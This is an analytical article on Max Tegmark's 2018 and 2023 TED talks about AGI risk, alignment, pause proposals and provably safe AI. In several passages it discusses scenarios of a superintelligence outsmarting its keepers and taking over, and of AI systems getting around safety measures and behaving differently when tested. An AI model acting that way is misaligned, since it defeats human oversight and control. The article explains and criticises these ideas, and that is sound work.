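# Max Tegmark's TED talks on AI, 2018 and 2023

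## The 2018 talk: power, steering and destination

Max Tegmark's two short TED talks on artificial intelligence, from 2018 and 2023, are about what may happen when machines can do everything that human minds can do. In the first, *How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI*, he compared AI to a rocket, which needs power, steering and a destination, and asked his audience to plan for a good future. In the second, he said that things had gone worse than he had feared.

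Tegmark is a Swedish-American physicist and a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). His early work was in cosmology, where he developed tools for analysing the microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe (Wiggers, 2018, *Physicist Max Tegmark on the promise and pitfalls of artificial intelligence*). Much of the 2018 talk comes from his popular book *Life 3.0* (2017). He co-founded and leads the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technology.

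Three terms recur in both talks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans at all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. Value alignment means making an AI understand human goals, adopt them and keep them.

Tegmark gave the first talk in Vancouver on 11 April 2018, at a conference with the theme "The Age of Amazement". The TED Blog's notes on the session, *After the end of history …* (2018), list five speakers, including the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who warned that information technology could make dictatorships more efficient than democracies. Tegmark began with 13.8 billion years of cosmic history. He sorted life into stages by how much of itself it can redesign. Bacteria are "Life 1.0", because they learn nothing during their lifetimes. Humans are "Life 2.0", because they can install new "software" in their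 brains, such as languages and job skills. "Life 3.0", which does not yet exist, could redesign its hardware as well. Pacemakers and cochlear implants may have brought people to Life 2.1.

The rocket comparison comes from Tegmark's friend Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn likes to point out that building a powerful rocket is not enough, because somebody also has to work out how to steer it and where to go. Tegmark discussed power, steering and destination in that order.

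### Power

Tegmark defines intelligence as "our ability to accomplish complex goals", according to the corrected subtitles on Amara (*How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI*). He wanted a definition that covers both brains and machines and rules out what he calls carbon chauvinism, the idea "that you can only be smart if you're made of meat". The definition doesn't specify whether an intelligent thing is conscious or which goals it pursues. A system could therefore be very intelligent in this sense and pursue a goal that no human shares, and Tegmark relies on this later when he explains why AGI could be dangerous.

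He gives before-and-after comparisons as evidence of progress. Robots that could not walk now do backflips, and AI that could not recognise faces now generates fake ones. He spends longest on AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that became the world's best Go player by playing against itself, without using the 3,000 years of human games. Tegmark was more impressed that it outdid AI researchers, who had spent decades handcrafting game-playing software, than that it beat human players. Much the same happened in chess, which programmers had worked on since 1950. If a program can learn a skill without experts first writing down what they know, the supply of expert knowledge no longer limits how fast AI improves.

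Tegmark considers how far AI will go by picturing a landscape in which every task is a place. Elevation represents how hard it is for AI to do the task at human level, and sea level represents what AI can do today. The sea is rising as AI improves. He first jokes that people should avoid careers at the waterfront, then asks whether the water will eventually cover all the land, which would mean that AI had reached AGI.

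In this framing, anyone who says there will always be jobs that humans do better is predicting that AGI will never arrive. Tegmark allows that people might still choose to keep some human jobs for income or purpose, but not because humans do the work better. AI research is also part of the landscape. Once the water covers it, AI can do the work of improving AI, and progress might no longer be limited to the human research timescale of years. AI that repeatedly improves itself might then far surpass human intelligence and become superintelligence. Researchers call this scenario an intelligence explosion.

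Tegmark calls an intelligence explosion a "controversial possibility", and the picture supports little more than that. The definition of AGI implies that AI could do AI research, but not that the research would go very fast, because experiments take time and computing power, and each improvement might be harder to find than the one before.

Tegmark reports that experts disagree about when AGI will arrive. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks it is hundreds of years away. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of DeepMind, was working to build it much sooner, and most AI researchers in recent surveys expected it within decades. Such surveys are weak evidence, since people who build AI have no special skill in forecasting. But Tegmark's argument requires only a serious chance that AGI will arrive within the lifetime of people now alive, and a reason to think that preparation takes a long time.

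### Steering

Here Tegmark introduces FLI and says that he loves technology because it is "why today is better than the Stone Age". He had used nearly the same line three years earlier, when Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial (Siegel, 2015, *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*). Tegmark is optimistic provided that people win what he calls the wisdom race, between the growing power of technology and the growing wisdom with which they manage it.

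Until now, he says, people have run that race by learning from mistakes. They invented the fire extinguisher after repeated accidents with fire, and the traffic light, seat belt and airbag after car crashes. This works only if each mistake leaves enough people alive and in charge to apply the lesson, which a mistake with nuclear weapons or AGI may not do. With these technologies, Tegmark says, people should plan ahead and get it right the first time, "because that might be the only time we'll get".

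Some people tell Tegmark that such talk is Luddite scaremongering. He answers that people at MIT call it safety engineering, and gives Apollo 11 as an example. Before the launch, NASA systematically went through everything that could go wrong when you put people on top of explosive fuel tanks and send them where nobody can help them. He argues that this was not scaremongering and that it made the mission succeed, and he wants the same for AGI.

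This answer is a good defence of worrying in advance, but it has problems as a model of how to make AGI safe. The first is that NASA did learn from mistakes. A fire during a ground test in January 1967 killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1, and the agency redesigned the capsule afterwards. Apollo 10 later flew to the Moon and rehearsed nearly everything except the landing. By the time Apollo 11 launched, engineers had a long record of failures to work from and a good theory of how rockets and orbits behave. Nobody has such a record or theory for a system more capable than its designers.

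A list of everything that could go wrong also contains only what somebody has thought of, so it gives much less protection against other dangers. In *Which Future?*, the physicist Nielsen (2026) describes a case where very good scientists missed the item that mattered. In 1954 the United States tested a thermonuclear bomb, Castle Bravo, on Bikini Atoll. Its designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15. They had believed that lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb, would stay inert, but it turned into tritium and fed the explosion. The fallout killed people (how many is in dispute) and exposed more than a thousand to serious radiation. Yet Nielsen also tells a story that favours Tegmark, because it shows that careful thought beforehand can deal with a danger somebody has named. In 1946 physicists investigated whether a thermonuclear explosion might ignite the nitrogen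 in the atmosphere and end almost all life on Earth, and they correctly concluded that it would not.

Tegmark's own account of AGI implies another difference. A rocket has no goals, so it cannot notice a safety measure and find a way around it, and engineers can test its parts one at a time without the parts behaving differently because they are being tested. If a safety measure blocked one of its goals, a system that is good at accomplishing complex goals might find a way around the measure and behave differently under test. The comparison therefore supports doing the safety work before the launch, but it gives no reason to expect that the work will succeed as it did in 1969.

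Nielsen's treatment of fire also complicates Tegmark's first example. Societies made fire safe through building materials, fire codes, detectors and fire services, rather than by building safeguards into matches. As of 2014, the United States spent more than $300 billion a year on these measures. Tegmark's 2018 programme is mostly about making the AI itself safe, with little on making the world harder to damage.

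Tegmark does offer a set of principles. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held a conference at Asilomar in California, where AI researchers and others drew up a list of 23. According to FLI, at least 90% of the participants supported each principle on the final list. Over 1,000 AI researchers and industry leaders had signed the list by the time of the talk. Tegmark picked out three principles and sometimes worded them more strongly than FLI's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) does.

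The first is the principle that states should avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Tegmark adds that most AI researchers want to go further and stigmatise and ban these weapons, as biologists and chemists successfully pushed for bans on biological and chemical weapons. He says that because those scientists took a stand, biology and chemistry now mostly bring new medicines rather than new ways of killing people.

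Second, he says people should mitigate inequality that AI causes. If AI makes the economic pie dramatically bigger and people still cannot divide it so that everyone is better off, "then shame on us", he says, to applause. Under the vaguer written principles, AI should benefit "as many people as possible" and its prosperity should be "shared broadly". *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, a critical essay on a University of Wisconsin site, points out that subsistence payments to people who lose their jobs, alongside enormous wealth for others, could satisfy both. A world where everyone is slightly better off and a few people own nearly everything would also pass Tegmark's spoken test.

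The third principle is to invest much more in AI safety research. Tegmark asked the audience to raise a hand if their computer had ever crashed, and many did. As AI takes charge of more decisions and infrastructure, he said, people must turn today's "buggy and hackable computers" into systems they can trust. He did not explain how in the 2018 talk.

Safety research in his sense includes value alignment, and he explains why with the example of the West African black rhino. Humans drove it extinct because they were smarter than the rhinos and had different goals, not because they were "a bunch of evil rhinoceros haters". He argues that the threat from AGI is likewise competence rather than malice, since an AGI could do great harm by pursuing a goal that differs from ours. In Amara's text, Tegmark says here that AGI is "by definition smarter than us", though a few minutes earlier he had defined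 it as matching humans at all tasks. The two statements are compatible because machines already beat people at many things, so a machine that at least matched people at everything would be ahead overall.

The rhino example is a little less clean than Tegmark makes it, because poachers killed the rhinos on purpose, for their horns. But they didn't need to hate rhinos to do that, so his point holds. The more important difference is a hopeful one, since rhinos had no part in making humans, whereas people will build AGI and can try to shape its goals. Tegmark says this requires machines to understand our goals, adopt them and retain them, which are separate problems. A system might misunderstand what people want, understand it perfectly but not pursue it, or start with the right goals and lose them as it learns and changes. He then asks whose goals these should be.

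### Destination

Tegmark complains that almost nobody talks about the destination, "not even here at TED". He starts with an opinion poll that he and FLI ran, and says he was struck to find "that most people actually want us to build superintelligence". Respondents agreed most strongly that life should spread into the cosmos. They agreed much less about who or what should be in charge, and not at all about the role of humans.

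The poll does not show what "most people" want. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) covers the first 14,866 people to take an online questionnaire that accompanied *Life 3.0*. They chose to take part, and presumably many did so because they were interested in the book. Two months after the talk, Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, put a similar question to a representative sample of 2,000 American adults. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. Only 31% supported developing it and 27% opposed it. About a third expected it to be harmful on balance, including 12% who thought it would be extremely bad and might lead to human extinction. Support was 45% among people with computer science or programming experience and 23%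 among those without, which suggests how much recruiting respondents through a book on AI might skew a result.

Later polling supports Tegmark's claim even less. His own organization, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), no longer reports that the public wants superintelligence built. In *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64% of 2,000 American adults said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. FLI campaigns for that kind of limit, and the question differs from the one in 2018, so the two figures do not measure a trend.

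*Life 3.0* describes twelve possible futures. On stage Tegmark had time for four.

In the first, people build superintelligence and keep it under human control, "like an enslaved god", with no connection to the internet, and use it to create unimaginable technology and wealth for whoever controls it. Some of Tegmark's colleagues like this option, but he raises three worries. Power corrupts, as Lord Acton warned, and humans may not be wise enough to handle this much power. Enslaving a superior mind may be wrong in itself. The superintelligence might also outsmart its keepers, break out and take over. The journalist Bloodworth (2018), in an essay on the book, thought the moral worry was well founded but expected people to try to enslave a superintelligence anyway. He quotes Tegmark's remark that humans have "a long tradition of treating other intelligent entities as slaves".

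In the second future, humans give up control of AI. Other colleagues of Tegmark's are fine with AI taking over, and even with human extinction, as long as they see the AIs as worthy descendants, like children. Tegmark asks how anyone would know that the AIs had adopted our best values and were not "unconscious zombies tricking us into anthropomorphizing them". If the AIs felt nothing, no one would be left to enjoy what humans had passed on. He also thinks that people who don't want human extinction should "have a say in the matter, too".

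A listener who dislikes both might prefer to stop where things are. Tegmark replies that "low-tech is suicide from a cosmic perspective". Without much better technology, he argues, humanity will go extinct, and the only question is whether an asteroid, a supervolcano or something else will be the cause. This is true over long enough periods, but killer asteroids are rare, so the argument is compatible with waiting decades or centuries before building AGI. He also treats better technology and AGI as inseparable. People might learn to deflect asteroids with much better telescopes and rockets, and with AI that falls well short of human ability in most other things. His four futures don't include one with advanced technology but no AGI.

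Tegmark prefers an AGI that nobody enslaves and that "treats us well because its values are aligned with ours". He credits the idea to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who named it friendly AI. He says it could eliminate disease, poverty and crime, and give people the freedom to choose among many kinds of good experiences. It compares well with the other options because it doesn't require permanently imprisoning a superior mind, keeps humans alive, and protects them from asteroids.

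However, two of his earlier objections also apply here. If people cannot tell whether their AI descendants have truly adopted human values, they cannot tell whether a friendly AI has either. And if it turned out unfriendly, it would be just as able to take over as the enslaved god and would face fewer barriers. Tegmark presents the option conditionally ("if we can do this, it could be awesome"), and in 2018 he offered no method for achieving the outcome he preferred or for checking that it had been achieved.

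Tegmark recognizes that friendly AI raises the question of whose goals count, and he responds by asking the audience what kind of future they want. He asks whether it should be politically right or left, a pious society with strict moral rules or a hedonistic free-for-all like the Burning Man festival, and whether they would prefer beautiful forests or atoms rearranged into computers for virtual experiences. With friendly AI, he says, people could build all of these and each person could choose where to live, because resources would be astronomical and only the laws of physics would limit them.

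Abundance helps when people quarrel because there is not enough land or money for everyone's plan, but other quarrels are about how somebody else lives. A religious believer who thinks a practice is gravely wrong will still object to it in the society next door. Someone also has to decide whether a pious society may forbid its members to leave, and what it may teach children who never chose to live there. Whoever settles such matters has placed individual freedom of choice above the other values on offer. That ranking is a common liberal one and may well be right, but it is an answer to "whose goals?" and Tegmark gives no argument for it.

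His menu also has no option for people who want a world without superintelligence, since a superintelligence would run the whole arrangement. By the standard he applied to human extinction, they should have a say too.

The New American, a conservative US magazine, made a different complaint about the talk. It argued that "values" are just whatever people happen to value at the moment, so without an objective standard nobody can speak of our "best" ones. Tegmark could reply that people can reach an agreement without first resolving their disagreement about the foundations of ethics. The Asilomar list takes roughly this approach. It calls for superintelligence to serve "widely shared ethical ideals", but does not specify which ideals those are or how widely people must share them.

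Tegmark also speaks of friendly AI as one thing with one set of values, but several companies and governments might each build an AGI and align it with different people. Aligning one of them well would not determine how the others behave. Nielsen makes a similar point about AI models for designing viruses. He expects many organisations to build versions without guardrails, whatever safety measures are possible in principle.

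### Reception

The *FLI June, 2018 Newsletter* (Kumar, 2018) announced the talk's online release that month. TED's page for the talk showed 1,663,696 plays in June 2026.

The press coverage was mostly lurid. *TED Talk* (Hoare, 2018), a report for the British tabloid the Daily Star, ran on 14 June under a headline about robots that would "make us SLAVES" before wiping humanity out. In the talk, people enslave the AI. Hoare also misquoted "enslaved god" as "enslaved dog", and wrote that "many researchers" would welcome an AI takeover, when Tegmark had spoken of colleagues who are fine with one. The Daily Mail also printed "enslaved dog", and The New American copied the error from the Mail. In 2023 the Indonesian news site VIVA still recalled Tegmark's 2018 warning as one about humans becoming enslaved.

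Published responses from AI researchers to the talk itself are hard to find. The more considered commentary, such as Bloodworth's, dealt with the book.

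## The 2023 talk: what Tegmark said had gone wrong

Tegmark gave his second TED talk on 17 October 2023 in San Francisco, at TED AI, TED's first conference on AI. OpenAI had released ChatGPT eleven months earlier. *Insights from TED's first AI conference* (Dücker, 2024) describes a single day of more than 30 talks at the Herbst Theater. TED released a ten-minute podcast version of Tegmark's talk, *How to keep AI under control* (Tegmark, 2023), on 22 December.

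### The diagnosis

Tegmark reminded the audience that he had warned about superintelligence five years earlier, and said events had gone even worse than he expected. According to Video Highlight's *How to Keep AI Under Control*, an automatic summary of the talk, his two main reasons were that AI had improved very fast and that governments had let the companies go ahead without meaningful regulation. He showed the 2018 landscape of tasks again, with much more of it now under water.

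His complaint about governments was fair for the kind of rule he had in mind. China had introduced rules for generative AI that August, but they deal mainly with content and the duties of services offered to the public. The European Union was still negotiating its AI Act. Two weeks after the talk, President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to report their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

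In 2018 Tegmark had said that most AI researchers expected AGI within decades. In his 2023 talk he cited forecasts of a few years, and said that some experts expected superintelligence only a few years after AGI. The cardiologist Eric Topol, who also spoke that day, quotes him as saying it would be two or three years "before we get outsmarted" (Topol, in *The TED AI Conference*). Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, told the same audience that he stood by his 2009 forecast of a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. AI researchers in general expected a longer wait. Grace and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 of them that autumn for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, 13 years sooner than in a similar survey a year before.

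To show how fast AI was advancing, Tegmark showed that robots could now dance. He also compared two pictures that the image generator Midjourney had made from the same prompt a year apart, and played a fake video of Tom Cruise. The pictures are good evidence of progress in image generation, but a dancing robot is weaker evidence of progress toward AGI, since engineers can choreograph the routine in advance.

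Language mattered more to his argument. Some people argued that large language models could already pass the Turing test, in which a machine must be mistaken for a human in written conversation, while sceptics replied that the models do not really understand the world. Tegmark answered with a finding from his own group, a map of the world inside Llama-2, a language model made by Meta. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of many places through the model, recorded its internal activity, and fitted a simple linear formula to convert that activity into latitude and longitude. The formula also worked for places they had left out of the fitting, so the model had stored more than which words tend to follow which. But a formula can also pick out information that a model never uses, so the map is weaker evidence about how Llama-2 reasons.

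Tegmark then turned to what happens once machines surpass people. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, said in a 1951 lecture that people should at some stage expect the machines to take control, and Tegmark presented this as the default outcome. Turing said this in passing and gave little argument for it beyond the claim that machines would soon outstrip human powers. A machine that was better than people at every task would end up in charge of them only if its goals conflicted with theirs or if people gradually handed it their decisions. Tegmark had used the black rhino in 2018 to argue that goals would conflict, but in 2023 he relied more on statements from the people building the systems.

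He quoted Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had said that the bad case was "lights out for all of us", and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had put the risk at 10 to 25%. Amodei was speaking of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation, including through people misusing AI, though the summary describes his figure as the risk of human extinction. Nobody has a method for calculating such numbers, and an executive may gain from making a product sound powerful. Still, companies seldom tell the public that their product might kill everyone, and these statements would make it hard for them to claim later that they had not been warned.

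The opening speaker, the AI researcher Andrew Ng, held the opposite view. He compared fear of AI to the early fear of electricity and said, according to Dücker, "We don't need less AI, we need more". He pointed out that engineers had made aviation safe and proposed the same discipline for AI. This resembles what Tegmark had called safety engineering in 2018, but Ng concluded from it that nobody needs to stop. The aviation example supports Ng's conclusion if AI accidents stay small enough to learn from, which Tegmark denies. Topol regretted that the two men gave separate talks and never debated each other.

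### The demand

Tegmark asked for a pause in the race to superintelligence but said he did not want to pause AI as a whole. He said companies should stop obsessively training ever larger models that nobody understands, but people could go on using and improving the tools they can control.

Tegmark had campaigned for something similar in March 2023, when FLI published an open letter asking AI laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the most advanced model. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, but the companies did not pause. Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) six months later that he had not expected them to stop, and that their executives were locked in a "race to the bottom". Musk's conduct fits this description, since he founded the AI company xAI in the year he signed. Topol reports that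 Legg told the TED AI audience he would gladly slow AI down if he had a magic wand, but that he did not have one.

The case for a pause depends heavily on how much people would lose by it. Dücker quotes Tegmark as saying that "almost none" of the benefits people are excited about require superintelligence. Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024) reports that he returned to the point at the Web Summit technology conference that year, when he asked the audience to imagine someone claiming that biotechnology, including human cloning, must stay unregulated or society would lose its vaccines. Nobody would believe it, he said, because companies can meet legal safety standards and still invent medicines.

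This argument is persuasive for the many uses of AI that need only a good specialised tool, but less certain for medicine as a whole. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Nobody yet knows whether finding cures that quickly would require systems far beyond today's. If it would, a long pause would lead to many preventable deaths. If tools short of superintelligence are enough, Tegmark is right that little would be lost.

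Tegmark closed with Icarus, the boy in Greek myth who flew too near the sun on wings of feathers and wax. He said that AI has given people wonderful intellectual wings and that they should not let hubris ruin them. In Ovid's version, Icarus's father also warns him against flying too low, where the sea would weigh down the feathers, so the story suits someone who wants a lot of AI but no superintelligence. However, Icarus could see the sun, while AI developers do not know at what level of capability they would lose control.

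A week after the talk, Tegmark gave the US Senate a more detailed policy. Tegmark (2023), in *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark*, sorts AI into three classes:

- Narrow systems do one task or work in one domain.
- Controllable general-purpose systems handle many tasks, with general ability up to about that of the brightest humans, and may exceed them in some domains.
- Uncontrollable systems, or superintelligence, far exceed humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

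He says that society can get nearly all the benefits anyone has yet conceived of from current systems, with decades of growth still to come. He wants to require an independent audit and a licence before anyone deploys highly capable general-purpose systems, or narrow ones for high-risk uses such as critical infrastructure. Developers would have to prove that their systems are suitable. Tegmark wants the government to forbid even the development of uncontrollable AI, at least until people can be "absolutely certain" that they can control it. He also proposes a federal AI authority, a register of large purchases of computing hardware and large training runs, and legal liability for the harm that general-purpose systems cause.

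Tegmark's models for regulating AI are the agencies that approve aircraft and medicines, and he argues that industry itself needs regulation. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, he writes, the United States authorised no new nuclear plants for over 30 years. The example supports his argument less than he suggests, because American utilities had been cancelling reactor orders for several years before the accident.

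A larger problem with the classification is that Tegmark assumes what his opponents dispute when he writes that humans "by definition" cannot understand or effectively control superintelligence. His own research gives more reason for hope. In a later talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) conjectures that the more intelligent a neural network is, the larger the share of its knowledge it will be able to turn into code that people can check. It is also unclear where AGI belongs in the classification. A system that only matched humans at everything would seem to fall into the controllable class, yet in December 2023 Tegmark said in *Provably Safe AI* that AGI should be illegal without provable, or at least quantitative, safety bounds.

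In the Senate statement, "proof" means evidence that satisfies an auditor, as it does for a new drug. In the December talk, Tegmark rejected proof "in the weak sense of persuading some judge" and asked for a guarantee that the laws of physics make the harm impossible. No drug company has had to meet that standard. A legislator could adopt the licensing scheme without requiring that guarantee, and the scheme would then rest on tests and expert judgement.

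### The two talks compared

With the shorter timeline, Tegmark's argument depends more on forecasts. In 2018 he needed only a serious chance of AGI within a lifetime, because he was asking for more research and forethought, which would be useful in any case. A pause has large downsides, and it is much harder to justify if AGI is 40 years away. Tegmark's estimate has since become looser. Two years after the talk he told The World, in *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025), that AI was still far below human level at some tasks, that estimates of the remaining time ran to two, five or ten years, and that he was "very humble" about it. His case for acting early can still hold, because he thinks researchers are closer to building superintelligence than to controlling it.

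He also changed his mind about whom to address. In 2018 he said "our species" was trying to build AGI, "motivated by curiosity and economics", and the danger was complacency. In Amara's text of the talk, he says people might drift "like a rudderless ship" towards their own obsolescence. In 2023 he named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as companies whose stated goal is AGI, and criticised governments for failing to regulate them. In his Senate statement he blamed "perverse profit incentives". His remedy changed accordingly. In 2018 he had presented principles that people could sign voluntarily. One of the Asilomar principles, which he did not mention on stage, is that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Hassabis and Musk both signed the list and went on to lead companies in the race. If competition draws even people who agree with him into the race, he needs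 a law that binds all of them at once.

In 2023 Tegmark's technical proposal relied on proof instead of value alignment. Humans would write a specification for a tool, and a powerful AI would write the tool together with a proof that it meets the specification. The tool would not need good values, and nobody would have to trust the AI that wrote it. This avoids a problem with the earlier plan, which offered no way to tell whether a machine had adopted human values. Deciding whose goals count also becomes easier, at least for small tools, because people with different values can agree on what it means for a program to add numbers correctly.

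In 2023 Tegmark also concentrated on one future that people should avoid, whereas in 2018 he had offered four and asked which they wanted. The new approach can probably win wider support, since people who would never agree on a pious or a permissive society can agree that they do not want machines to take over. But his complaint in 2018 that almost nobody talks about the destination now applies to his own talk, since a pause would leave open what people should do when it ends.

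The sharpest contrast is with his 2018 remark that "low-tech is suicide". In a podcast interview in the spring of 2023, which Madhav wrote up in *Summary* for an online forum, Tegmark called the AI race a "suicide race" rather than an arms race. He also changed how he used asteroids in his argument. In 2018 he cited them as a reason to develop better technology. His 2023 essay *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* compares superintelligence to an approaching asteroid, which people are meeting with denial, mockery and resignation.

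The two positions are consistent if advanced technology does not require superintelligence. Tegmark adds that option in the 2023 talk; it was not among the four futures he described in 2018. By 2025 he was saying that controllable tools could do much of the work of curing cancer and even of travelling to the stars. He has not withdrawn his claim that humanity needs better technology to survive, but he no longer assumes that it must build AGI to get that technology, so the asteroid argument is no longer a reason to hurry towards AGI.

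The proof programme partly continued what Tegmark had argued in 2018. In his TED talk that year, he had already asked for trustworthy systems in place of hackable ones, and he traces the programme to "Intelligible Intelligence", a lecture he also gave that year.

### What became of the demand

FLI made its demand stricter in October 2025. In its 2023 letter, it had asked for a six-month pause. It now called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, with no set end date, until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing it.

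The condition about public support is hard to reconcile with Tegmark's 2018 statement at TED that most people wanted superintelligence. If his online questionnaire had been a fair sample, much of the required support would already have existed. FLI's 2025 poll suggests that the condition would be hard to meet. Support in a poll is also a fairly weak safeguard, because it can change quickly and respondents may know little about the risk.

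For nearly three years after the talk, the leading companies kept racing. Then 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signatories said that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, much as Tegmark had in 2023.

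In September Amodei wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, and warned of a "race to the bottom", the phrase Tegmark had used three years earlier. Altman and Musk quickly agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, while President Trump said that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the danger. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomed the point about commercial incentives but objected to letting the industry police itself. He also noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

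Amodei answered part of this objection in November with principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five, including outside audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, and a speed limit on AI that improves AI. Under the speed limit, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Amodei also delayed the training of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days. Amodei opposes a general pause, however, and argues that the size of the risk depends on how carefully people build AI. He would let development continue under supervision, whereas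 Tegmark would ban superintelligence until its developers can show that it is safe.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called even this milder plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules to suit itself, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Congress had passed none of the three main proposals by early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a federal regulator that could block dangerous models, as Tegmark recommended in his Senate statement. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to Tegmark's licences, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act follows another of Tegmark's recommendations by making developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm others. Neither goes as far as the ban on developing superintelligence that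 he wants.

Tegmark's language has become starker. At the end of October the Italian site Zazoom, in *Max Tegmark lancia l’allarme sull’intelligenza artificiale* (2026), ran a headline in which he described a technology out of control, with Musk and Altman as prisoners of the same race. In an interview reported in InternetUA's *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом* (2026), he told the physicist Brian Keating that people should think of superintelligence as a new species, because it could copy itself and build factories to make more robots. He said humans keep horses because they like them or find them useful, and destroy ants that get in the way. If robots wanted to cover California with data centres, he said, they might come to see people who resisted as an obstacle.

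The ant example makes the same point as the rhino example in 2018, that indifference can kill without hatred. The comparison with a species is more doubtful, because natural selection gave animals a drive to survive and reproduce, while a machine that can copy itself may not want to. Tegmark also asked Keating why people should agree to stop being in charge of the Earth. In 2018 he had raised that objection with colleagues who would accept human extinction, and he now directs it at the companies.

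## How the 2023 proposal for provably safe AI works

The technical half of the 2023 talk begins with the limits of testing. AI companies evaluate new models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, but Tegmark told the audience that this was not enough, according to Video Highlight's summary. Testers find a risk if a model explains how to make a nerve agent, but a model that refuses every time they ask might still answer a question they didn't think to try. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) write in *Provably Safe Systems* that evaluations can "prove the presence of problems, but not the absence of problems". The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said nearly the same about software testing around 1970.

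Tegmark published the paper with Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher in California, six weeks before the talk. The limits of testing are often tolerable for ordinary software, because users run into the remaining bugs by chance and engineers fix them. Tegmark and Omohundro worry about an intelligent adversary, either a hostile AI or a person using AI, that would search for the cases testers missed, so they want a guarantee that covers every case.

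### Specifications, proofs and checkers

A specification is an exact, formal statement of what a program must and must not do. For a program that sorts numbers, it could require the output to be in ascending order and to contain every number exactly as many times as the input does. Without the second requirement, a program that always returned an empty list would pass. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification for every permitted input. A proof checker is a small program that tests whether each step of a proof is valid.

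People have verified software this way for decades, but slowly. Tegmark and Omohundro mention seL4, the core of an operating system, whose creators wrote the code and the proofs "with gargantuan effort". Dafny, a programming language with a built-in tool for proving that code meets its specification, automates part of the work. In complicated cases the programmer must still supply hints, such as a statement that stays true each time a loop repeats. The proposal depends on AI doing this work instead.

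Tegmark and Omohundro would start with computer security rather than a specification like "don't drive humanity extinct". They think it is "quite easy" to state formally that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. This specification would not exclude a thief with a stolen password, since the password is valid, but it would rule out a large class of attacks that exploit mistakes in code.

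### Using an AI that nobody trusts

In the simplest version of the proposal, a human writes the specification, a powerful AI writes the program and the proof, and the program runs only if a proof checker accepts the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro call such a program proof-carrying code. The term comes from the computer scientist George Necula, who used it in the 1990s for more modest guarantees, for example that a program never treats text as a number.

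The checker rejects a bogus proof even if the program and the proof are too long for anybody to read and the AI that wrote them is dishonest. It confirms that every line of the proof either is an axiom (an accepted starting point) or follows from earlier lines by one of a few fixed rules. The AI could still refuse to produce a proof, or add something harmful that the specification fails to forbid, but it could not get a program that breaks the specification past a sound checker. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore let AI write the program and the proof but never the checker.

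This arrangement is practical because finding a proof is far harder than checking one. In December 2023 Tegmark compared finding a proof to looking for a needle in a haystack, which is easy to recognise once found. A proof is a string of symbols. With only two symbols to choose from, there would be 2^n possible strings of length n, so each extra symbol would double the number to search. The time to check a proof grows only in proportion to its length. A checker for Metamath, a system for writing mathematics in full formal detail, can handle proofs from all of mainstream mathematics with about 300 lines of Python, which a programmer could read in an afternoon.

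Splitting a proof into parts makes the search much easier. Suppose a proof is 40 binary symbols long. A blind search might have to go through 2^40 strings, or about 1.1 trillion. If the AI can find a halfway statement and prove each half in 20 symbols, it has to try at most 2^20 + 2^20 strings, or about 2 million, which is roughly 500,000 times fewer.

A halfway statement shortens the search for a proof only if it is a good one, and finding a good one can be the hardest part of the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro expect language models to help because these models can plan informally, as people do. They also point out that good programmers already split large programs into parts and have an argument in mind for why each part works, so the AI would often be filling in an existing plan.

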